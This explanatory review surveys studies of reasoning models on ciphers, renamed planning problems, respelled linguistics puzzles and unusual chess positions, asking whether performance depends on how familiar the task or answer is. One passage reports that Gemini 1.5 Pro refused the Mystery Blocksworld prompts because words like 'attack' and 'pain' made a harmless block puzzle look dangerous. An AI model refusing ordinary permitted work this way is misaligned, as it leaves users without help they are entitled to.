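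### Two possible sources of the remaining sensitivity

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways o1-preview could have remained sensitive to probability. The simpler one is text generation, because a model trained to predict text should tend to produce probable text whenever it writes, including in its chain of thought. Prabhakar and colleagues had already found this tendency in GPT-4's step-by-step answers.

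The other possible source of a bias towards probable answers is selection among chains of reasoning. If o1-preview generates several chains and selects one partly by how plausible its answer looks, it will tend to favour those that end in ordinary English. It could then decode "STAZ" correctly in one chain, reach "STAY" in another, and select "STAY". Such selection could create the bias or strengthen an existing one.

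The two explanations predict different chains of thought. If the bias came from generation, the model would replace correct letters with more probable ones as it wrote. If it came from selection, some chains would contain a complete and correct answer that the model later dropped. A researcher who could read the chains could count how often each happened. McCoy and colleagues had only the chains' lengths, and either kind of mistake could occur in a long chain or a short one. OpenAI had also not published enough about o1 for outsiders to know whether it chose among chains.

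OpenAI did publish several chains of thought from o1-preview with its announcement, including one in which the model worked on a cipher. Each pair of coded letters stood for one letter of the message, and the model had to discover this rule from an example. This task differs from decoding a shift cipher with a stated shift, and a single showcase problem is not enough to estimate how often a model makes a particular kind of mistake.

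Reasoning training could also create a frequency effect of its own, a possibility that McCoy and colleagues do not discuss. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on abstract puzzles, argues in *OpenAI o1 Results* that o1 is less likely to make mistakes when its training included many artificial chains of thought with a similar sequence of steps. This is also an outsider's interpretation. If it is right, a model would do best on procedures that were common in its training chains, regardless of how common they were on the web. Checking this would require counting the procedures in those chains, which OpenAI has not released.

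McCoy and colleagues see the overall pattern as support for their view that a model's training shapes its strengths and weaknesses. Training for reasoning would explain why o1-preview did so well on rule-based tasks, and training on next-word prediction would explain why it remained sensitive to probability. They had to assume that o1-preview was trained substantially on next-word prediction, because they found no explicit statement of this in OpenAI's documentation. The assumption is reasonable, but the explanation does not predict the size of the gap.

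To fix this, the researchers suggest adding components that don't work probabilistically, such as a module that runs Python code. A short program can shift letters by 12 places as easily as by 13, whether or not the result is English words. But the model would still have to write the right program and copy its output accurately.

### Strong and weak conclusions

The reliability of the differences between scores depends partly on the number of examples. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p measured on n examples. Most conditions in the original datasets had 100 examples, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for a score near 50% and 2.7 points for a score of 92%. The difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of less than about 14 points could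 plausibly be due to chance.

At 45 points, the output-probability effect on ciphers is far outside that range and about eight times its standard error. The same pattern appears in three other tasks and in the token counts for all four. Together, these results are strong evidence that likely answers were easier for o1-preview. Article swapping contributes the least, because in that task the question is jumbled as well as the answer.

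The tests also strongly support the conclusion that o1-preview handled rare tasks much better than the earlier models. The improvement on second-letter acronyms, from GPT-4's 3% to 99.9%, is too large to be explained by chance or small differences in settings. The cause is less certain because the study did not test the same model before its reasoning training, or GPT-4o, which OpenAI itself used for comparison. Newer training text and other changes since GPT-4 could account for part of the gain.

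The conclusion that o1-preview was still sensitive to task frequency is weaker. It rests on differences in token use for two of the five task pairs, and on accuracy in two tasks that the researchers made harder. The accuracy results have plausible alternative explanations, because reverse sorting may be difficult in itself, and shifting letters in the wrong direction still gives the right answer in rot-13. The researchers did not make acronyms, Pig Latin or linear functions harder, so high scores could have hidden a gap in those tasks, or there may have been none.

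McCoy and colleagues also show only standard errors for these comparisons, whereas in the published "Embers" study they used regressions to account for factors such as text length. A formal test would have been especially useful for the two ciphers. If both used the same sentences, the researchers could have compared the results sentence by sentence, which would detect a smaller difference than comparing the two overall scores.

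The researchers write that o1-preview was sensitive to task frequency in at least some cases, and that this sensitivity may be visible only when the examples are hard enough. The evidence supports this cautious claim better than it supports a general rule about reasoning models. Their two explanations for the remaining sensitivity are hypotheses that the study did not test, so they have even less support.

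One of the researchers, Shunyu Yao, worked for OpenAI by the time the paper appeared. According to the paper's statement of competing interests, the work was an addendum to a project he had completed before joining the company, and he did not contribute to the speculation about how o1 works. His job does not seem a strong reason to doubt the results, which include both weaknesses and improvements in OpenAI's new model.

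A more serious limit is that the study covers only one early model. OpenAI called o1-preview an early version, and its announcement included much higher scores for the full o1 model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems with one attempt at each, and o1 solved 74.4%. A model that improved as much on ciphers could have reached the maximum score even on jumbled sentences, or it could have kept a gap that only harder messages would reveal.

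## Cipher tests of later reasoning models

Several research groups have tested reasoning models newer than o1-preview on ciphers, though not to repeat McCoy and colleagues' comparisons. Most of the models date from December 2024 to early 2025. Each group also changed the task, such as the message length or whether the prompt stated the rule, which limits comparison with o1-preview.

### Near-perfect scores on likely words

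Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, came closest to repeating Prabhakar and colleagues' test of GPT-4. They were testing a method for writing better prompts, and one of their tasks reused the coded seven-letter words from that earlier work. They used 25 words for each shift from 1 to 25, or 625 in all, but took them only from the most probable of the five bins.

When simply asked to reason step by step, OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, decoded 93.6% of the words at its lowest effort setting, 97.4% at medium and 98.4% at the highest. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, another early reasoning model, scored 80.0%, almost the same as the ordinary model GPT-4o (79.5%).

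Chen and colleagues do not give accuracy for each shift, but the totals limit how large o3-mini's gap between common and rare shifts could be. At the highest setting, it got 10 words wrong. Even if all 10 came from the 22 shifts other than 1, 3 and 13, its accuracy on those rare shifts would be 540 out of 550, or 98.2%, a gap of 1.8 points. At the lowest setting, with 40 mistakes, the gap could be at most 7.3 points. GPT-4's gap in 2023 was more than 45 points.

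These scores are so close to 100% that a ceiling effect is likely, partly because the words are short. If o3-mini's letter errors were independent, getting 98.4% of words correct would mean that it got about 0.23% of letters wrong. At that rate, it would decode an 80-letter sentence correctly only 83% of the time, so sentences of that length could reveal a difference between shifts. The test also used only likely words, whereas o1-preview had done worse on rot-12 than on rot-13 only when the message was unlikely.

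When another prompt asked o3-mini to identify a strategy first, its score at the highest setting fell from 98.4% to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format, so a reasoning model's low score on a cipher test can have little to do with its ability to solve ciphers.

### Nonsense as the correct answer

Rahmatullah Musawi and Lu Sheng used much less likely answers in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. They took 25 short English phrases, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 random strings, such as "olksad twuqwej", and tested each with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. None of these shifts is its own inverse, so the objection about the symmetry of rot-13 does not apply. But rot-3 is both the most common and the easiest of the four, so it is hard to separate frequency from difficulty.

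GPT-4o provides a baseline from before reasoning training. With shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the English phrases, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense. It was much better at producing likely answers, and it did better on rot-3 than on the other shifts only when the answer was English. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorized what ordinary words look like in rot-3. They also asked it to write a Python function for each problem, and every function gave the right output, for every shift and both kinds of text.

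The only reasoning model they tested on more than one message was QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared it with Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning Alibaba model of the same size, and reported the following accuracy.

| Task | QwQ-32B, shifts of 3, 6 and 9 | Qwen2.5-32B, shifts of 3, 6 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding English | 20%, 8%, 8% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Encoding nonsense | 4%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
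| Decoding nonsense | 0%, 0%, 0% | 8%, 0%, 0% |

With 25 texts per shift, QwQ-32B encoded nine English phrases correctly and Qwen2.5-32B encoded none, which is probably a real improvement. QwQ-32B encoded only one nonsense text correctly. Output probability does not explain this gap between English and nonsense, because the correct encoding looks like gibberish in both cases, while the inputs differ in probability. The most important comparison, between decoding English and decoding nonsense, is missing for QwQ-32B.

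QwQ-32B's zero scores on decoding nonsense are weak evidence about its ability. Its reasoning frequently cast doubt on its answers because the decoded text was not English, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. The limit was 1,024 tokens, which is very low for a model trained to reason at length, and with a larger one it might have answered correctly. Musawi and Lu also ran the model with 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing its internal numbers less precisely. The doubts are still a sign of sensitivity to output probability, since they arose because the answers were unlikely text.

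The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 is only anecdotal. Because its server was unstable in February 2025, Musawi and Lu tested it only on the rot-3 phrase that GPT-4o had partly turned into English. R1 decoded the phrase correctly after a long chain of thought containing repeated objections that the result made no sense in English. It failed in all five attempts to encode the same nonsense text.

R1's five wrong encodings were all very close to correct. Four had the right letters with two neighbours swapped, such as "udnelr" for "udnler", and the fifth had one wrong letter. None of the changes made the text look more like English, so they seem to be slips in assembling the answer rather than substitutions like GPT-4o's. Five attempts at one phrase cannot show how often R1 made such slips, or whether it made fewer with English.

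### Common and rare ciphers in CipherBank

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on a much larger set of problems in *CipherBank*. They prepared 262 short texts that imitate private records, such as a sentence with a person's name, birth date and passport number, and encrypted each one with nine ciphers. The prompt showed three other messages in plain and coded form without naming the cipher. The model had to work out the rule from these examples and decode a new message. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly, ignoring capitalization.

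Three of the ciphers replace letters by a fixed scheme. Rot-13 was also used in the earlier experiments. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so that A becomes Z and B becomes Y. Polybius replaces each letter with its row and column numbers in a grid. If rot-13 is the most common of these online, a frequency account predicts that it will have the highest scores. Each cell in the table gives accuracy (in per cent), first with the examples alone and then with a description of the rule added to the prompt. Li and colleagues did not report results for o1 with the rule description.

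| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash | Polybius |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 32.4 / 41.6 | 14.9 / 27.9 | 2.3 / 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73.3 / 88.4 | 58.8 / 86.5 | 44.3 / 72.7 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 46.2 / 54.2 | 68.3 / 72.1 | 47.0 / 50.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 59.9 / not reported | 79.0 / not reported | 79.4 / not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ordinary) | 83.2 / 92.8 | 75.2 / 82.1 | 72.9 / 78.2 |

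When the prompt gave only examples, the scores for both DeepSeek models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the predicted order, but o1 and o1-mini both scored about 20 points higher on Atbash than on rot-13. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) suggests that GPT models decode Atbash imprecisely because their training text lacks Atbash sequences. That would fit the CipherBank scores for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which decoded 38% of the rot-13 messages and 3% of the Atbash ones, but it can't explain why o1 scored higher on Atbash.

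Part of o1's low rot-13 score comes from answers that bore little resemblance to the message. Li and colleagues' breakdown of errors by type implies that o1 failed in this way on 46 of the 262 rot-13 messages but only 2 of the Atbash ones. Without those cases, o1 would have scored 73% on rot-13 and 80% on Atbash, a difference that could be due to chance. It is unclear why o1 would fail so completely on a familiar cipher, though Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overanalyse simple problems.

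When the prompt described the rule, R1's accuracy advantage on rot-13 over Atbash shrank from 14.5 points to 1.8. So most of the apparent frequency gap came from identifying the cipher, and R1 could apply either rule about equally well. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base network, still scored 13.7 points higher on rot-13 than on Atbash when given the rule. The two models also differed on ParityShift, a cipher Li and colleagues designed, which moves each letter one place forward or back depending on whether its character code is even or odd. R1's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 74.4% when the prompt gave the rule, while V3's stayed at about 1%.

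That gives some support to the view that reasoning training helps models apply rare rules, but CipherBank was not designed to test it. Li and colleagues did not measure how often each cipher occurs in training text, and the ciphers differ in difficulty. Polybius, for example, turns every letter into two numbers, and CipherBank's version uses a grid arranged by a keyword. Even when told the general rule, a model has to reconstruct that grid from the examples. This extra work could easily account for R1's remaining gap of about 16 points between rot-13 and Polybius.

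Another reason for caution is that comparing models from different companies shows little about what reasoning training did to frequency gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not a reasoning model, but it had the highest average of all 18 models across the nine ciphers, at 45.1%, ahead of o1 at 40.6% and R1 at 25.9%. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so Claude could also write out its work. Its lead depends heavily on two ciphers, ParityShift and writing the text backwards, on which it beat o1 by more than 45 points each. o1 did better on five of the other seven.

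### Likely and unlikely messages in CipherBank

CipherBank provides better evidence on output probability, because Li and colleagues compared different messages under the same ciphers. In one comparison, they took the 40 messages with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and added noise to them. For example, "Card Number" became "Card Numbr", and a date label gained a bracketed comment. R1's average accuracy over six ciphers fell from 38.5% to 10.4%, o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 59.2% to 25.1%.

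The noise also made some messages longer and added unusual punctuation, and both create more chances for error. Length alone probably can't account for the drop. In a separate comparison across all nine ciphers, R1's score fell by about a third when the average message grew from 70 to 182 characters, whereas the noise reduced it by nearly three quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by almost nothing on longer messages but more than halved with noise. Punctuation is harder to rule out, because Li and colleagues do not report how often a model restored the ordinary spelling or corrected unusual punctuation.

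With o1-preview, unlikely messages seemed to expose a weakness on rarer ciphers. If they did the same with R1, its advantage on rot-13 over Atbash should have grown as the messages got noisier. The advantage rose from 6 points to 10.5, but with only 40 messages that change could be chance.

Li and colleagues also compared records of private data with more familiar text, such as quotations from Shakespeare. R1 averaged 46.6% on the familiar text and 29.4% on the records, and o1-mini averaged 44.0% and 29.0%. These sets seem to have contained only about 23 messages per cipher, since most of the scores are multiples of 1/23. A model could also recognize a famous quotation from a few decoded words and complete it from memory, which it could not do with a passport number. On this smaller set of records, R1 scored lower on rot-13 (57.9%) than on Atbash (71.0%), the reverse of its order on the full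 benchmark.

Li and colleagues label answers "semantic inference" when they fit the general meaning of a message but do not follow from its letters. In one example, a model changed a sergeant in the homicide department to a manager in finance. On rot-13, their percentages correspond to 28 such errors for DeepSeek-V3, 19 for o1-mini, 5 for o1 and 3 for R1, out of 262 messages each. By this measure, R1 was much less likely than V3 to replace the message with plausible text.

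However, some other error types may have the same cause. About 30% of R1's mistakes on rot-13 were errors in names, such as "Learn" for "Ledia". The Bayesian explanation predicts such errors, because a name is usually a less likely string than an ordinary word. But context is also least useful for correcting a misread letter in a name, so the cause is as uncertain as it was for o1-preview's errors on jumbled sentences. Another 21% of the mistakes kept the sentence's meaning but changed its layout. One answer turned a sentence about Ledia into a list beginning "Name: Ledia; Nationality: American". The worked examples in the prompt used similar lists, which would have made that layout more probable.

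### The lack of tests on current models

As of October 2026, no research paper appears to have repeated McCoy and colleagues' paired tests on o3, GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, any of their successors or a current open model, though an unpublished test or one outside the research literature would be easy to miss. The 2025 cipher scores therefore describe an early generation of reasoning models and do not show how current ones would perform.

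Newer models have attempted much harder cryptography problems. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find working attacks on ciphers. In its first tier, success rates ranged from 65.3% for the open model GLM-5.2 to 85.7% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with a task counted as solved if either of two runs produced a working attack. Models that can do this are unlikely to struggle with short rot-12 messages, but the benchmark does not compare common and rare variants of a task or likely and unlikely answers. An agent that can run code can also use a program to shift the letters, and the result would then be weak evidence about the model's own chain of thought.

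A useful repetition would state the shift and include messages long and unlikely enough to produce errors. It would also set a token limit high enough that a model that spends tokens reconsidering a nonsense answer can still finish. Researchers could also measure a model's bias toward particular shifts. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to do this with small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families. The model receives random letters and must choose which shift produced them. Random letters do not favour any shift, so a consistent bias toward one, such as 13, would have to come from the model.

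## Planning problems and language puzzles restated in unfamiliar words

The planning tests cover newer models than the cipher tests do, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rot-12 is a rare procedure, whereas the planning tests describe a well-known kind of problem in unfamiliar words. The rules stay the same, so a model that only applies the rules should do equally well with either wording.

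### Blocksworld in three vocabularies

Blocksworld is a classic problem in automated planning, the study of how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a blue block is on top of an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange one on top of the blue one. The shortest plan has four actions: unstack the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the blue one.

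PlanBench, a 2022 set of planning tests from Arizona State University, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Its Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems but replaces the vocabulary with English words unrelated to blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) added a third version that uses random strings instead. The table shows the action of unstacking one block from another in each version.

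| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Unstack block A from block B | Feast object a from object b | wio5amhq7814n006 object_0 object_1 |
| True before | A is on B; A is clear; the hand is empty | a craves b; province a; harmony | b6e9q4r60gagvdcn object_0 object_1; tv30k33pzoulq16w object_0; cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| True afterwards | The hand is holding A; B is clear | pain a; province b | a46zhwykn6jvbabk object_0; tv30k33pzoulq16w object_1 |

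In every version, the action also makes the facts in the "true before" row false. The prompt states all these rules, so a solver does not need to know that "harmony" stands for an empty hand. In Mystery Blocksworld, the four-action plan for the blue and orange blocks becomes feast, succumb, attack and overcome.

### o1-preview on PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini about a week after their release in September 2024. They extended the tests the next month in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the models' accuracy on prompts without a worked example.

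| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ordinary) | 54.8% | 0% | not listed |
| Llama 3.1 405B (ordinary) | 62.6% | 0.8% | not listed |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward (planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Valmeekam and colleagues do not list individual scores for ordinary models on the random strings, but say that earlier models scored zero.

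o1-preview did much better than any earlier model in all three versions, but it lost 45 percentage points when the words changed to those of Mystery Blocksworld and about 60 when they changed to random strings. The drop was not peculiar to blocks. On Logistics, a set of problems about delivering packages, o1-preview solved 94% in the ordinary wording and 52% with random strings.

At Blocksworld in its usual wording, o1-mini was no better than the best ordinary models. It scored slightly lower than Llama 3.1 on that version but 18 points higher on Mystery Blocksworld. If better planning were the only difference, o1-mini should have beaten Llama 3.1 on both, so these scores suggest that reasoning models also depended less on familiar words. With random strings, however, o1-mini lost nearly all of this advantage.

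Fast Downward is a classical planner, a program that searches through sequences of actions using a formal description of the rules. It doesn't use the meanings of names, so its perfect scores show that the renamed problems were still solvable. It took a fraction of a second per problem, while o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on Blocksworld, 83 on Mystery Blocksworld and 111 on the version with random strings.

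o1-preview was less accurate on problems that needed longer plans, even in familiar words. On 110 larger problems in the ordinary wording, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions. A fixed chance of error per action would not explain such a large drop, since tripling the plan length would lower accuracy only from 97.8% to about 94% (0.978³). Larger problems also have more blocks to keep track of and more ways to choose a bad order. In Mystery Blocksworld, accuracy fell quickly with plan length even in the original set, where the longest plans need only 16 actions.

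On the Mystery problems, o1-preview's average number of thinking tokens rose with the length of the shortest plan. Valmeekam and colleagues also saw token use level off, and suspected that this early version had a limit on tokens per problem. Such a limit would probably lower performance most on renamed problems, which took the longest, so it may explain part of the gap.

o1-preview also gave up more often on unfamiliar wording. In a run with random strings and one worked example, it declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. It never did this on ordinary Blocksworld.

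### Planning tests of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on much harder problems and later added models from Google's Gemini 3 series. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from an international planning competition, 360 in all. The domains include Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) and Miconic (taking elevator passengers to their floors). In a second version of the tasks, they replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

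| System | Standard tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (ordinary) | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Every model solved fewer tasks after the renaming. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model, but it did not shrink steadily from one model to the next. GPT-5 solved more standard tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but lost a larger share of them, and Gemini 3 Pro lost about the same share as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that plan better therefore do not always depend less on familiar words.

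Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks could be partly due to chance, since it attempted each task only once. After the renaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 more tasks in Spanner, a domain about collecting tools and tightening nuts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 4 more in Transport, which involves delivering packages. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse in the other seven domains, which may be a sign of a small real effect.

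The totals also depend on how hard the tasks are. A given model will solve some tasks in either wording and fail others in both. Renaming can only change the result for tasks of intermediate difficulty, so a test with more of those would probably show a larger gap.

Random strings did not always hide what the problem was. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile (robots painting floor tiles), but never the other four domains. Once it recognized Blocksworld, the task was again a common one despite the new wording, and the model could draw on what it had learned about that problem, such as the common strategy of putting every block on the table before building the goal.

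However, recognition does not seem to explain the high score. In the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized, it solved 104 standard tasks and 97 obfuscated ones. In the four it did not recognize, it solved 141 standard tasks and 134 obfuscated ones. The net loss was seven tasks in each group. A model that depended on recognition should have lost more in the domains it did not recognize. This comparison is rough because the domains differ in difficulty, and a model may use a similarity without writing it down.

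Gemini 3.1 Pro also used substantially more thinking tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. A few of its failures may therefore have come from running out of tokens, as may have happened with o1-preview.

### Respelled language puzzles

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver works out the grammar from these examples and uses it to translate new ones. Contestants don't need to know the language, but a model that learned some Finnish from the web could answer a Finnish puzzle without this reasoning.

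To prevent this, Khouja and colleagues respelled the foreign text by swapping letters consistently throughout each puzzle. They could not swap letters at random, because the spelling often contains the pattern that the solver has to find. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, and -suz after o or u. If only e and u changed places, the vowels in each pair would no longer be similar. The researchers therefore replaced such pairs together, so that e and i might become o and u.

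Each puzzle had its own set of rules for producing up to six respellings. The respelled puzzles left out the names of languages and places but kept loanwords that a solver would need. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers.

The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles and at most 48% on the respelled ones, and GPT-5 scored highest. Reasoning helped on the respelled puzzles. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with thinking mode on and 30% with it off. Only that setting differed, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than most comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models.

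When Khouja and colleagues counted only the worst of the six respellings for each question, GPT-5's score fell from 48% to 29%. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But if the model sometimes gets a question right and sometimes wrong, the worst of six attempts will score below the average even if the spelling makes no difference. Giving GPT-5 the same spelling six times would show how much of the drop is ordinary variation.

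The 11-point gap could arise even if the model reasons equally well on the respelled puzzles. It could reason its way to 48% of the answers in either spelling, and also know enough of the real languages to answer about a fifth of the remaining questions on the originals, which would raise its score there to 59%. The model would then have two ways to answer the original puzzles, reasoning and knowledge of the language, just as GPT-4 may have had two ways to do rot-13.

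Two further results support this explanation. Khouja and colleagues removed the example sentences, so that nobody could work out the answers from the puzzle. GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling, compared with 2% when respelled, and in one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh. Among the hardest puzzles, respelling also lowered scores more when the language had more speakers, for reasoning models as well as ordinary ones. The number of speakers is a rough stand-in for the amount of text in a language, so a frequency account predicts this trend. In *LINGOLY*, the benchmark that LingOly-TOO extends, Bean and colleagues (2024) had already found that scores were generally higher for languages with more text available.

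### Other effects of renaming

Renaming could lower a score for reasons other than unfamiliar wording. For example, it could stop models from repeating memorized answers to published problems. Corrêa and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new tasks, and every model still did worse after the renaming. Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five puzzles from 2025 before the puzzles appeared online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, scored 25% on the originals and 20% on the respelled versions, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 10% and 8%. Five puzzles are too few to measure gaps this small, but all four models scored lower on the respelled versions.

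Strange letter sequences might also be harder for any solver, including one that knows nothing about the language. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people who spoke only English. The half who saw the original spelling averaged 21.7%, and the half who saw a respelled version averaged 16.0%. The 5.7-point difference is of borderline statistical significance, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.059 in two analyses. Scores also had little room to fall, because guessing would have earned about 9%.

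It is less clear how the models compare with these people. Khouja and colleagues report two different drops in the models' average score on the same six puzzles, from 45% to 37% in the main text and from 27.8% to 15.0% in an appendix. They also write in the main text that reasoning models lost about as much as the human participants. If that is right, strange spelling alone could account for the reasoning models' loss on these puzzles.

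But the six puzzles use languages such as Warlpiri and Umbrian, where prior knowledge would help least. The models' scores fell by 57 to 59 points on individual puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian. Odd spelling is unlikely to lower scores that much, although the researchers did not test people on those puzzles.

Tokenization is another possible cause. A random string usually takes many more tokens than a common word, which could make it harder for a model to keep track of each name. This cannot explain much of o1-preview's 45-point loss on Mystery Blocksworld, which uses ordinary English words such as "feast" and "harmony". It could have contributed to the larger loss with random strings, but neither planning study isolates its effect there.

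Khouja and colleagues tested the effect of tokenization on the puzzles using Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model that predates reasoning training. With normal tokens, it scored 8.7% on the originals and 5.0% on the respelled versions. Splitting the foreign text into single-character tokens gave scores of 5.3% and 3.5%, and putting dashes between the letters gave 5.1% and 4.5%. Neither change improved the score on respelled text, so they conclude that tokenization alone does not explain the gap.

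The same figures are also consistent with a partial effect. The gap shrank from 3.7 points to 1.8 with single characters and to 0.6 with dashes, mainly because the original puzzles became harder. Familiar tokens apparently helped Aya with the original spelling. They could have helped because they suited the grammar, or because whole-word tokens matched vocabulary learned in training, and only the second would count as prior knowledge. Aya also scored below 9%, so its results are weak evidence about GPT-5.

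Mystery Blocksworld raises a different problem because its words have meanings that could mislead a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery prompts, and the accompanying safety ratings gave a medium probability of dangerous content. Words such as "attack" and "pain" had made a puzzle about blocks look harmful. But o1-preview did worse with random strings, which have no such meanings, than with the Mystery words, so a large drop in performance can occur without misleading vocabulary.

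But that comparison cannot show how much the misleading meanings hurt performance, because the random-string version also used a new prompt format and longer names. Mystery Blocksworld had also been public for about two years, so o1-preview may have seen it in training. Valmeekam and colleagues made the random version because of this possibility.

The loss of helpful meaning is the hardest cause to separate from unfamiliarity. The phrase "on top of" suggests that two blocks can't each be on top of the other and that the upper one has to move first, but its replacement, "craves", suggests neither. A model might fail on renamed problems because these hints are missing rather than because the text is rare.

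Valmeekam and colleagues partly tested this by giving GPT-4 a key that translated every Mystery term back into blocks. GPT-4 solved 35% of the problems in ordinary Blocksworld, one in 600 in the Mystery version without the key, and 10% with it. The key should have restored most of the lost accuracy if missing hints had been the whole problem, but GPT-4 also had to translate the problem, plan, and translate the answer back, and it could make a mistake at each stage. The test would be more informative on a current reasoning model, which could write out all of these steps.

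A better control would change meaning and familiarity separately. One version of Blocksworld could replace "stack" with a rare synonym such as "superpose", which keeps the meaning. Another could use common but neutral words, such as the names of colours, to remove the meaning without adding a false one or splitting into many tokens. If accuracy fell only in the second version, lost meaning would be the more likely cause. Neither planning study included such a pair.

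*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a method for language puzzles that keeps the original spelling. The researchers delete individual examples from a puzzle and record which questions depend on them. A model that still answers a question correctly without an example it requires must have guessed or used knowledge from outside the puzzle.

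## Unusual chess positions and rare programming languages

A test with one common variant and one rare variant can show a gap, but not how performance changes in between. Some researchers have therefore graded test material by how far it probably is from the models' training text. A sharp drop only on the most distant material would suggest that a model learned a rule that works for most cases, while a steady decline would suggest that it depends on similar examples. However, very unusual material also tends to differ from common material in other ways, including difficulty.

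### Chess positions at three distances

Chess suits this method because the rules are the same in every position, and public databases record which positions people have reached. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared three groups of 500 positions:

- Opening positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
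- Random-play positions come from 10 random legal moves by each side. None is in the database, but most of the pieces are still on the board and some of the usual structure remains.
- Scattered positions have both kings and up to 10 other pieces per side on random squares. Many could never arise in a real game.

The three groups are ordered by distance, but the gaps between them are unknown. The second and third both have a database count of zero, so the result is three ordered points rather than a measured curve.

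Each model received a position as a line of text and had to recommend one move without tools. Stockfish, an engine that plays far better than any person, then evaluated the position before and after the move. The drop in its evaluation is the centipawn loss, measured in hundredths of a pawn. If a player is ahead by 150 centipawns before a move and by 30 after it, the move lost 120. A move that loses fewer than 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned that loss to every illegal move.

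The table shows the average centipawn loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

| Model | Opening | Random-play | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning (2025) | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
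| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning (2025) | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off (2026) | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

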